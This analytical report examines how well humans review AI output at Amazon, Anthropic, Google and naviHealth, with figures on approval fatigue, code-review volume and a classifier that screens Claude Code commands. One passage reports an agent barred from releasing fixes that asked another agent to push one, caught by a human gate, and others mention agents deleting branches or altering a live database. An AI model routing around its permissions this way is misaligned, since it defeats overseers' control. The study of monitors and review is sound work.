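Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents within a week in early March 2026, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). In the worst, on 5 March, shoppers could not check out, open their accounts or see prices for six hours. Amazon attributed that disruption to a faulty code deployment, according to *Amazon calls engineers to address issues caused by use of AI tools* (Tom's Hardware).

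The following Tuesday, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, held a meeting about the failures. In *'Proceed with caution'*, Rogelberg (2026) cites reports that attendance was mandatory and that the agenda included incidents with a "high blast radius", engineers' term for a faulty change that breaks many things at once. Amazon says it was the usual weekly operations meeting.

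The main dispute is over a document that staff prepared for the meeting. An early version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as one factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter, but somebody removed the reference before the meeting. The Financial Times saw both versions, according to Roytburg. The public record doesn't show whether the reference was removed to play down AI's role or because somebody had looked into the incidents and found that it was wrong.

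Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated page on an internal wiki. Amazon considers even this cause unrelated to AI and blames systems that let one team's error spread too far. It also says that the Financial Times corrected some of its original claims.

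Amazon's denial covers a few outages in one week, while the deleted line described a pattern that had lasted for months. So Amazon could be right about every incident in that week, and the draft could still be accurate about some of the earlier ones.

The wiki incident is also more relevant to human review than Amazon's description suggests. An engineer stood between the AI's advice and the live system, and could have ignored the advice but acted on it. Proper review would have meant opening the wiki page and noticing that it was out of date. An engineer who found the page without AI might have made the same mistake, but would have had a chance to see when it was last edited, which an AI's summary can leave out. How far the engineer is to blame therefore depends largely on whether the tool showed its source. The incident also shows that AI can contribute to an outage without writing any code,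 so the absence of AI-written code is only partly reassuring.

Accounts also conflict over what Amazon changed. Tom's Hardware reported that Treadwell had introduced a rule requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes before deployment. Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. The HR Digest's *In the faltering era of AI, Amazon conducts a deep dive* quotes a note, obtained by CNBC, in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction to changes in the most important parts of the Retail experience". Treadwell also promised more lasting safeguards, some "deterministic" (fixed rules that block a dangerous change every time) and some "agentic" (AI agents that do the checking).

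The quoted sentence doesn't mention AI. Amazon may have added steps for every change to critical systems, whether a person or an AI wrote it. It could then truthfully deny having a special rule for AI users, even though those users now faced more checks. This reading fits both the note and the denial, but Amazon hasn't confirmed it.

According to CNBC, Treadwell also acknowledged in the note that Amazon had not yet fully established "best practices and safeguards" for generative AI. Kiro had been available for about eight months by then.

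### KiroRank and Meta's Claudeonomics

The KiroRank leaderboard ranked employees by their activity on Kiro. Some employees gave AI agents pointless tasks to climb the ranking. This practice is known as tokenmaxxing, which means using as many tokens as possible to look like a keen user of AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon closed the leaderboard on 29 May 2026. Treadwell asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI."

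Amazon told employees that token use would not count in their performance reviews. Several told the Financial Times that they thought managers watched it anyway, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools, according to *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026). In 404 Media's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated*, an employee said they had cheated on the leaderboard after management said they weren't using AI enough.

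Amazon's descriptions of the leaderboard are hard to reconcile. A spokesperson called it an informal tracker built by a group of employees and said that it "was never intended to promote the use of AI for usage's sake", according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon shuts down employee-built KiroRank leaderboard* (2026). But according to the internal announcement, Amazon closed the leaderboard because it had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI tools. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) adds that heavy users earned internal badges. An employee who saw the badges and the announcement could reasonably have concluded that the company wanted high scores.

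Meta had a similar leaderboard, "Claudeonomics", which an employee built and named after Anthropic's AI model Claude. It listed the 250 heaviest token users among more than 85,000 staff and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that staff used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days and that some left agents running for hours to raise their totals. The employee took the site down in April 2026, two days after the news site The Information reported on it. According to the notice left in its place, the reason was that its data had been shared outside the company. Meta said the decision was the employee's own. The company also had an official token-use dashboard for software engineers.

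The top user at Meta used 281 billion tokens in that period. At about four characters per token, a person reading eight hours a day all month could read roughly one part in 50,000 of that. But an agent may process the same files hundreds of times while producing one short change, so the rest was not necessarily unchecked work. A token count is therefore almost useless for estimating how much there was to review.

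Tokenmaxxing, like the filler queries at MedTech, is good evidence that people respond when their AI usage is counted, but much weaker evidence about review. Amazon complained about the cost of computing. Review would suffer only if the filler took up engineers' time or got into real projects, and the accounts of KiroRank don't describe either.

### Whether the target weakened review

The timing gives the claim some support. Kiro appeared in July 2025, and the deleted line in the briefing document traced the incidents back to the third quarter, which began that month. But neither The Decoder nor Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, gives a date for the 80% target, so it's unclear whether Amazon set it before or after the December interruption. The output goals were for Stores teams in 2026, so they can't explain the December 2025 interruption in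 AWS, but they could have contributed to the March outages.

Roytburg notes that Amazon also laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in October, mostly middle managers, and another 16,000 in January. Outages might have risen because people who knew the systems had left, or because those who stayed had more to do. AI use was also spreading. If engineers use AI for 60% of all changes, and those changes are no riskier than the rest, AI will still be involved in about 60% of the outages that changes cause. Counting the outages that involve AI therefore can't show that AI makes outages more likely unless someone also counts the changes that went well.

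Staff testimony is more direct evidence about review. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an unnamed Amazon engineer as saying that people rely on AI so heavily that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". The engineer is in a position to know, but this is one person's impression of a company with thousands of engineers. The engineer also attributed the change to reliance on AI, not to a usage target, and automation bias would produce the same behaviour in a company that didn't measure AI use.

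More than half a dozen Amazon employees spoke to the Guardian, and People Matters retells their accounts. A software engineer in the retail division said that the pressure to use AI had led to worse code and more work. The engineer quoted by Nolan didn't connect pressure with quality. Another employee said the tools worked properly about one time in three, and that checking and correcting the output often took longer than doing the task herself. Her complaint implies that she was still checking the output. People with grievances are more likely to talk to reporters, so these accounts can show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

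There is direct evidence that checks were missing or failed, but not that the target was the cause. In December, the rule requiring a second person's approval did not yet exist, so nobody could have skipped that step in a hurry. In the wiki incident, an engineer trusted bad advice, and no public evidence connects that decision with a usage figure. Treadwell's reported remark about safeguards supports a more modest conclusion, that Amazon encouraged engineers to use AI widely before it had settled how they should check its output. An employer can make that mistake without a numerical target, although a target makes it harder to slow down.

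Amazon probably holds the records that would decide the matter:

- Code-review logs, which would show how large each change was, whether AI wrote any of it, how long a reviewer had it open and whether the reviewer asked for corrections.
- Kiro's permission logs, which would show how quickly users approve its requests and how many have turned them off.
- Reports from Amazon's "Correction of Error" process, in which staff analyse an incident after it happens. These would show whether anybody had reviewed the change and whether the error was visible to them.
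- The date and size of every team's goals for AI use and output.

Amazon has more than 2,100 retail teams with different goals, so it could repeat the comparison that MedTech's muddled memo made possible, this time measuring review time per change and faults found after release. Ideally, the teams would use AI equally heavily, so that reliance on AI could not explain a difference between them.

Amazon presumably did not assign tenfold goals at random, which would weaken the comparison. MedTech's comparison probably had the same problem to a lesser degree. If Amazon gave the goals to its most capable teams, those teams might keep their fault rates low despite hurried review, and the harm would be hard to see. Review time alone could also mislead, because small changes take less time to review than large ones.

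### Counting code that ships

Amazon now tracks "normalised deployments" instead of raw token totals. Accounts of the measure differ slightly. The Decoder describes it as useful AI-generated code, Tilo as a measure of engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code, and the Miami Herald, citing Business Insider, as AI-assisted code that ships. None gives a formula. "Normalised" presumably means Amazon adjusts the count for something, perhaps the number of engineers on a team.

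Counting shipped code is clearly better than counting tokens for limiting waste. It removes the easiest way to game the measure, because an agent that spends the night on a meaningless task uses plenty of tokens but ships nothing. Code also has to pass whatever tests and approvals are required before release, so everything counted has had at least some checking.

This measure could easily be worse for review, because it counts accepted output and each rejection lowers it. If managers judge the whole team by deployments, a rejection also counts against the reviewer. The author wants the change released, the reviewer has changes waiting for a colleague's approval, and being strict doesn't raise the count for either of them. The effect in practice depends on how managers use the figure. It may do no harm as a private statistic, but it becomes a throughput target if they attach a goal to it.

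A hypothetical team of eight engineers releases 40 changes a week. Each change needs half an hour of review, so review takes 20 of the team's 320 working hours. If the team triples its output, proper review takes 60 hours, which is manageable if the engineers spend some of the time AI saves them on reviewing. At ten times the output, review takes 200 hours, more than 60% of the team's working time. If the team still spends only 20 hours on it, each change gets three minutes. Automated tests can reduce human review time, but probably not by 90% for changes to important systems.

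Some of Amazon's own material suggests that review will come under pressure. HKU SPACE's *How frontier teams are reinventing AI-native development*, which describes teams at Amazon, reports that engineers are saving far more code than before but that the number of finished features reaching customers has not kept pace. The article attributes this mainly to agents that lack the knowledge to make good decisions. Whatever the reason, a team that wants more deployments now has to speed up the steps between writing and release, including review. Much of the burden falls on colleagues. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Shopify's chief executive, Toby Lütke, has complained of "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that other people then have to review.

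Engineers could also game the deployment count by splitting one change into five and shipping each separately. This might help, because small changes are easier to review, but it would inflate the count. A more harmful method is to ship code quickly and repair it later, so that the change and its repair both count as deployments. Amazon could guard against that by counting a change only after it has run for some weeks without needing a fix. David Loker of CodeRabbit, a code-review company, told Nolan that an increase in throughput is very easy to measure but its later consequences are not. The point is sound, though CodeRabbit has an interest in making it.

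Amazon's engineering leaders acknowledge much of this. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) tells engineers that token use, adoption rates and throughput metrics such as "code changes and reviews" are disconnected from what matters, and could do harm if managers treat them as targets. A count of completed reviews, for example, favours quick approval.

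The same memo defends the metrics on the grounds that they correlate well with the outputs that matter. Part of its evidence is that people who are not adopting AI "or increasing output metrics" are falling behind. This is partly circular because it uses output figures to support other figures. A correlation from a period when few people were trying to raise their numbers may also weaken once more people try. The warning against targets fits poorly with the target of 80% weekly use.

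Terkowitz writes that if AI tools don't help engineers with their work, "that is a finding, not a failing", and they should document the reasons and tell their manager. This could make it safer for engineers to decline to use AI for a task, but it does less for a busy reviewer who wants to send back a particular change. Tilo reports that the memo advises managers to ask why the lowest tenth of AI users are not using it effectively, and to check that the highest tenth are delivering correspondingly more. A manager could follow this advice without checking how many of the heaviest users' changes had failed after release.

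## Human approval of AI-written code and commands at Anthropic

The records that would settle the argument about Amazon are private, but Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published more than most employers about two human checks on AI. Its engineers approve code before it is merged into the company's shared codebase, and customers who use its coding agent, Claude Code, approve or refuse individual commands before the agent runs them. Neither check has a known usage quota. Even so, a large rise in the volume of code has strained code review, and people did very badly at reviewing commands when Anthropic tested them.

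### How much code there is to review

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write.

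Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus for its stock-market listing gives larger figures. It reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September, and that engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Montoro (2026) points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The prospectus also leaves out how much of this code went live without human edits.

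Estimates of AI's share of code can vary greatly depending on what is counted. In October 2025, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined an earlier claim of 90%. It put AI's share of merged lines at about 50%, but said the share was probably closer to 90% if single-use scripts were included. Anthropic similarly distinguishes its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more, which include scripts and experiments, from its own figure of 80% for merged code. The rise from 80% to 90% over the summer could therefore be partly a change in what the company counted, as could the jump from 8 to 45 in a single quarter. If the larger number includes unmerged experiments, much of that code never needed a reviewer.

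Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The number of lines is more relevant to review, though, because a reviewer has to read needlessly long changes as well as useful ones.

In this invented example, an engineer in 2024 spent 20 hours a week writing code and 5 hours reviewing colleagues' code, at 40 minutes per change. If the number of changes grows but their size stays the same, review time per change falls as follows.

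| Code per engineer | Time per change if review stays at 5 hours a week | Time per change if all 20 writing hours move to review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As in 2024 | 40 minutes | – |
| 8 times as much | 5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 45 times as much | 53 seconds | about 4½ minutes |

If review hours stay fixed while code output rises eightfold, each line gets an eighth of the review time it had. This is true even if changes grow larger instead of more numerous, though each change then gets more minutes. Reviewing at the old pace would take each engineer 40 hours a week, which is a full-time job. Eight times the output might be tolerable if engineers spent their former writing hours on review, but 45 times would be hopeless unless most of the code needed little reading.

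Some AI-written code needs little reading. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, and a reviewer who understands the pattern can probably check a batch like that without studying each fix from scratch. But Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck. Colleagues can't release their work until the reviewer gets to it, so reviewers face some of the pressure of a throughput target even if nobody has set one.

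### What "owning final approval" involves

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that an internal version of an agent called Claude Tag now merges more than half of all code. He says engineers concentrate on "directing, setting intent, and owning final approval."

According to Clinton, Anthropic sorts its codebase by risk and reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code". Some codebases always require a person's approval, but in others Claude can review and merge a change. The system then logs the reasons for the approval, and people examine a sample of these approvals, weighted towards the riskier ones. For code that Claude merges, "owning" the approval seems to mean being answerable for the result, even if no engineer read the change before it went in.

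Checking a sample of approvals afterwards is an audit, not human review. An audit can show that the AI reviewers keep missing a certain kind of bug, but the change that revealed the problem may already be live. Clinton doesn't say how large the sample is, what share of changes a person reads before merging, or how long those readings take, so readers can't tell how much human review remains. Anthropic says openly that it has automated part of the review, which is better than having engineers approve changes they haven't read.

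The automated checks begin before anyone writes code, when Claude reviews the design of a new project for security weaknesses. A team can approve its own project if Claude rates the risk as low enough. While Claude writes the code, a security tool checks it and suggests corrections. When the author submits the finished change as a pull request (a proposal to merge it), several AI agents review it, each looking for a narrow type of problem, and conventional scanning software also runs. Further tests check rules that must always hold, such as that one user can never read another's data, and trigger additional manual reviews.

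Clinton's argument that separate agents don't share biases and blind spots seems too strong. Different instructions will make two agents look for different things, but Claude is now both the main author and the main reviewer of Anthropic's code. If one copy of a model doesn't detect a danger in the code it writes, another copy may well miss it in review.

Human approval has also worked in at least one case. Anthropic has an agent that investigates faults in live systems and can propose fixes, but isn't permitted to release them. After a model upgrade, it messaged another Claude agent, which could write code, and asked it to push the fix. A human review gate caught the attempt. Clinton's lesson was to restrict what agents can reach, including other agents, rather than rely on their instructions. The designers hadn't foreseen this route, which is also a reason to keep a person at the points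 where an agent could get around its limits.

### What the automated reviewers catch

The share of pull requests that receive substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54%, which Clinton attributes to growing confidence in the agents' findings now that the agents must prove each one is valid. This is encouraging, but the figure measures comments rather than errors caught, and it would also rise if the code had become worse.

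Anthropic also ran its automated reviewer over past changes, which gives something closer to a detection rate. It found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. The company's checks at the time had missed these bugs, so catching a third of them is a real gain.

The result supports adding an automated reviewer to the human one much more than it supports replacing the human. If human reviewers catch 70 of 100 bugs and the automated reviewer catches 10 of the 30 they miss, the two together catch 80. If the company then drops the human reviewers, the total depends on how many of the other 70 the automated reviewer would have found. That number could be 65 or 35, and a study of past incidents can't provide it, because such a study includes only bugs that got past the human reviewers.

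Anthropic also reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than they did a year ago. On the most open-ended tasks, 76% of Claude Code sessions succeeded in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged success, and it counted a session only if the agent clearly completed the task without needing corrections. Better code would produce this trend, but less careful review would also contribute to some extent, because engineers don't correct errors they don't notice. The rise is too steep for inattention to explain most of it, and Claude has plainly improved, but the success rate doesn't measure how closely engineers review its work.

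### Google and the wider industry

At Google, AI generates 75% of new code and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Taken literally, this means Google still relies on human reviewers, while Anthropic has partly automated review. The statement doesn't cover how long reviews take or how often reviewers reject a change.

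About 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also finds that some parts of AI research are becoming automated "but humans remain involved". The 88% and Anthropic's 90% measure different things, and both could be true of the same company. If an engineer tells an agent what to build and the agent writes every line, the AI wrote the code and a human steered the change. The 88% also doesn't show how many changes people reviewed, because someone can steer a change without reading the result, and people may have reviewed some of the other 12%.

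*Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes a demanding review by a Google team. The team left an AI model to work for 11 hours on speeding up a public software toolkit. Two of its optimisations shipped, and the team rejected four in review, even though the codebase had nearly 17,000 automated tests. The project was a showcase for a product launch, and the engineers knew they would be publishing their decisions. It therefore shows what highly motivated reviewers can do with a few changes, but is little guide to routine review.

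Data from many companies suggest that review queues are growing. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reported in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025) that teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests, while review time rose by 91%. Review time includes time spent waiting for a reviewer, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers examined the code more closely.

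DORA, Google's research programme on software teams, has found that about 30% of developers trust AI output only a little or not at all, which gives them a reason to check it. In the DORA article *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, Conaway (2026) warns that people under pressure to maximise output may become more willing to accept poor AI-written code without rigorous review. The article has no figures on review time or unreviewed changes to support this prediction. Conaway recommends tracking how often teams have to rework code, which would expose some bad reviews after the fact.

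A few companies now deliberately skip human approval. Clinton reports that the software firm Intercom automatically approves 19% of its pull requests, and that its downtime from faulty changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled. If those are the easiest 19%, the policy could improve review of the rest by giving people more time for it. Automatic approval may not have caused the improvement, but Intercom's experience is evidence that removing a human check doesn't have to make software less reliable.

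The volume of code will push other companies the same way. GitHub, the platform where most of the world's programmers store their code, received about 1 billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. Anthropic notes that by the middle of 2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year. Many commits belong to private experiments that nobody needs to review, but the number of people able to review code can't have grown fourteenfold.

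### Approving commands in Claude Code

The second check is much smaller in scale. For most of its history, Claude Code has by default stopped before running a command or changing a file so that the user can see the action and approve or refuse it. These actions can be risky. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared server, and another that tried to alter a live database.

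Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts. It attributes the high rate to "approval fatigue", the same inattention to repeated requests that Mitchell and colleagues describe. By August the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It may have risen because users became less careful, Claude proposed fewer bad commands, or the mix of customers changed.

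A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that lets Claude Code act without asking for human approval. About 62% of users had either tried that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking before running shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic concludes from the 97% approval rate that many users approve prompts by reflex, but it also grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. This undermines the conclusion, because careful users would approve most of those commands too. Suppose a user sees 1,000 prompts, 10 of them for dangerous commands. A careful user refuses 9 of the dangerous commands, plus 21 harmless ones because they prefer another approach. A careless user refuses 30 harmless commands on a whim and approves all 10 dangerous ones. Both users approve 97% of prompts, but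 the careful user catches 90% of the dangerous commands and the careless user catches none.

In general, let $p$ be the share of prompts that are dangerous, $d$ the detection rate, and $f$ the share of harmless prompts that the user refuses anyway. The approval rate is

$$A = 1 - pd - (1-p)f$$

When $p$ is 1%, raising $d$ from 0 to 1 lowers the approval rate by one percentage point. Small differences in taste, which affect $f$, easily hide that drop.

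An approval rate can expose poor review when errors are common. Reviewers can't catch more errors than the total number of items they refuse, so $pd$ is at most $1-A$, and therefore

$$d \le \frac{1-A}{p}$$

If 10% of the commands had been dangerous and users approved 97%, they would have caught at most 30% of the dangerous ones. If only 1% had been dangerous, the 3% that users refused could have included all of them. The same reasoning applies to any reviewer, whether of code, insurance claims or X-rays. An approval rate alone shows that reviewers missed errors only when errors are more common than refusals, and establishing that requires an independent measurement of the errors.

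According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of its permission requests. This shows that the same people will object when they see a reason to. But users may disagree with a plan over taste or priorities, which aren't reasons to reject a command to list some files, so even a careful user would reject far more plans than commands.

### The test of 1,053 people

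To measure whether users catch dangerous commands, Anthropic needed to know which commands were dangerous, so it planted them in a test. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

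The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic compared them with the classifier behind its "auto mode", an AI model that decides whether each command may run. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and that the testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other cells in this table follow by subtraction.

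| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A popular compromise is to keep a person as a backup to the automated check. The second row shows that people caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. Using both checks would have raised the detection rate in this test only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

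People also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had seen 50 or more earlier prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but part of the drop could arise because careless testers click faster, get through more prompts and so make up more of the late results. Comparing the same testers early and late would separate the two explanations, but each tester saw only one dangerous command.

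Fatigue also can't fully explain the failures, because people missed about 83% of dangerous commands before they'd had much time to tire. Some may not have recognised the danger. Others may have approved commands without reading the prompt, a habit learned from years of software pop-ups. The test doesn't distinguish lack of skill, which calls for training, from lack of attention, which calls for fewer prompts.

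The 13.6% may not carry over to developers at work. The testers had no project of their own to lose and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. A developer who has spent a month on a database will probably look harder at a command that deletes it. But the testers also knew that somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. To match the classifier, real users would have to do roughly six times better than the testers, which would be surprising.

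No known quota required the testers to send a certain number of queries or accept a certain share of Claude's commands, and they had full authority to refuse any command with one click. Anthropic doesn't explain how it paid them, so payment per finished task could have encouraged them to hurry. But quotas can't be the only cause of nominal review, because a check can also fail when it requires too many decisions, nearly all of which turn out not to matter.

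Reviewing every prompt can be discouraging even for a developer with no usage target. Anthropic estimates that the prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At 20 seconds each, 150 prompts take 50 minutes. If one prompt in several thousand is dangerous, a developer could spend that time every day for weeks without catching anything.

### Replacing weak human checks with automated ones

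Anthropic responded by making auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers from August 2026. Most commands now run without a prompt, and a classifier blocks those it flags as dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code resumes prompting the user.

The case for auto mode is strong where human review is as weak as the test suggests. People let through 86.4% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier let through 11%. A lower miss rate doesn't guarantee less harm, because an agent running unattended will do more, and some of what it does will be dangerous. But on these figures, it would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before auto mode let more of them through than people did. Two human reviewers with the same miss rate, working independently, would catch about 25% between them, compared with the classifier's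 89%. Amazon's new peer-review rule has better prospects, because a colleague who reviews a few risky requests can probably pay closer attention than someone clicking through their hundredth prompt.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of each mode's sessions was flagged. If, hypothetically, it was 1% for manual approval and 3% for auto mode, then 10,000 sessions in each mode would include about 6 harmful ones with manual approval and 7 in auto mode, and auto mode would have no advantage. Users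 also chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because it sells Claude Code and a product that interrupts less is easier to sell. It reports that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. That interest is a good reason to want an outside group to repeat the test with real developers, but it doesn't make the result wrong. The company published counts that others can check for consistency, and the finding reflects badly on a safeguard that it had itself offered as the default. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, and the share the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. Those tests don't show how well people review commands.

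Anthropic compared its classifier with people clicking through prompts, because that is what most users do. In March, when the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions taken from real sessions, Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads every action. With such a small sample, the true miss rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Nobody has published a test of careful reviewers who see five prompts a day instead of a hundred. They might do far better than 13.6%, in which case it would be sensible to have the classifier send people only the few prompts that need judgement.

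In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, somebody who asks Claude to "clean up" a pull request may not want it to overwrite the project's history. Users have an advantage in judging such cases because they know what they meant, while the classifier has to infer it. The 1,053 people in the test had little of this advantage because they were working on someone else's tasks, so the 5% of the classifier's misses that they caught may well understate what a project's owner would catch.

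Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. The advice is reasonable, but it won't help much if users review those actions through the same stream of prompts, which they approve 97% of the time. Effective review requires someone to set aside time for a small number of actions and to know the system well enough to see what could go wrong.

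Auto mode also shifts human work from approving commands to approving code. The self-driving vehicle company Nuro runs agents overnight and has finished pull requests ready for review by morning. Its engineers no longer approve commands one at a time, which on this evidence is little loss. But they have more code to approve and less time for each change, as the table above describes.

The evidence doesn't yet justify replacing people in that second kind of approval. Anthropic tests its new AI code reviewers by inserting malicious changes, a form of seeded error, and keeps them under human supervision until it trusts them. Clinton reports no such test of the engineers. Without one, Anthropic can show that its agents catch bugs that people missed, but it can't show how many bugs its people would catch that the agents miss.

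## Claim review at UnitedHealth's naviHealth and at Cigna

Former staff of naviHealth, which belongs to the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, say their managers penalised them for disagreeing with a computer model. naviHealth helps decide how long insurers will pay for older patients to recover in nursing homes, and in 2022 and 2023 it set targets for keeping those stays close to the length the model predicted. There is no public evidence that Amazon or Anthropic penalised engineers for rejecting an AI system's output. At Cigna, another large insurer, doctors reportedly rejected claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Patients have sued both insurers, which deny wrongdoing.

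### How naviHealth ends payment for a nursing-home stay

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. About half of the people on Medicare get it through Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers to cover them. After a hospital stay, traditional Medicare typically pays for up to 100 days in a nursing home if the patient needs daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation. Medicare Advantage insurers have to cover the same care, but they save money when patients go home sooner.

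Many of these insurers hire naviHealth to manage the stays. UnitedHealth bought the company in 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker’s. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated it in a 2023 series, which the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints. UnitedHealth's own account is in a court filing, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The two accounts broadly agree on the steps:

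1. A case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis, living situation and abilities, such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon.
2. A tool called nH Predict compares the patient with a database of 6 million earlier patients and estimates the length of the stay. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease, it estimated 17 days.
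3. The case manager uses the estimate to help choose a date for reviewing the patient's records.
4. At that review, the case manager either approves more days or refers the case to one of naviHealth's physicians. Case managers can't deny care themselves.
5. The physician decides. After a denial, the patient can appeal, and either leaves the nursing home or risks having to pay for the rest of the stay.

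Nobody disputes that a physician makes every denial, but people disagree about how much the estimate influences steps 4 and 5. UnitedHealth says its physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient individually and don't rely on nH Predict.

At least one record suggests otherwise. In 2019 nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of care. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still couldn't dress herself or push a walker without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth physician cited the estimate in asserting that she no longer qualified for coverage, according to records STAT obtained. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". Walter's insurer was Security Health Plan, and UnitedHealth didn't yet own naviHealth, so her case doesn't establish what UnitedHealth's physicians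 do now.

Case managers described a similar problem in internal messages from 2021, after the takeover. They complained that physicians were cutting off coverage for patients whom the case managers had clearly marked as not ready to leave, including some who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior naviHealth manager told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and that it trains its physicians to read every document in a case.

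The physicians probably have minutes for each case, though perhaps not many. naviHealth now has about 1,500 case managers working on continuing stays and about 122 physicians. One case manager told STAT in 2023 that they had 27 patients. If that is typical and stays last 17 days, about 27 stays would end per physician each working day, leaving about a quarter of an hour for each. Physicians' real caseloads may be lighter, because some patients leave without a dispute, or heavier, because physicians also rule on requests to enter a nursing home. Fifteen minutes is enough to review a simple case but not a 300-page file.

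### The 3% and 1% targets

Internal documents obtained by STAT show that case managers were told to keep stays within 3% of nH Predict's estimates in 2022, and that the 2023 goal was a variance of "<1% overall". A naviHealth spokesperson didn't deny that the 1% target existed but disputed claims about how managers used it.

Applied to a single stay, the target would be absurdly tight. For an estimate of 16.6 days, 1% is 0.166 days, or about four hours, and 3% is about 12 hours. A patient who needed one more night would break either limit. But the target applied to total days across a group of patients. If $P_i$ is the predicted stay of patient $i$ and $A_i$ is the actual stay, the 2023 target was roughly

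$$\sum_i A_i \le 1.01 \sum_i P_i$$

Ten patients with a combined estimate of 100 days could stay a total of 101 days. The next table uses ten invented patients, each with an estimate of 16.6 days, so their combined limit is 167.7 days.

| What happens to the ten patients | Total days | Target met? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All leave as predicted | 166.0 | Yes |
| One stays an extra day | 167.0 | Yes |
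| One stays five extra days | 171.0 | No |
| One stays five extra days and another returns to hospital after three days | 157.4 | Yes |

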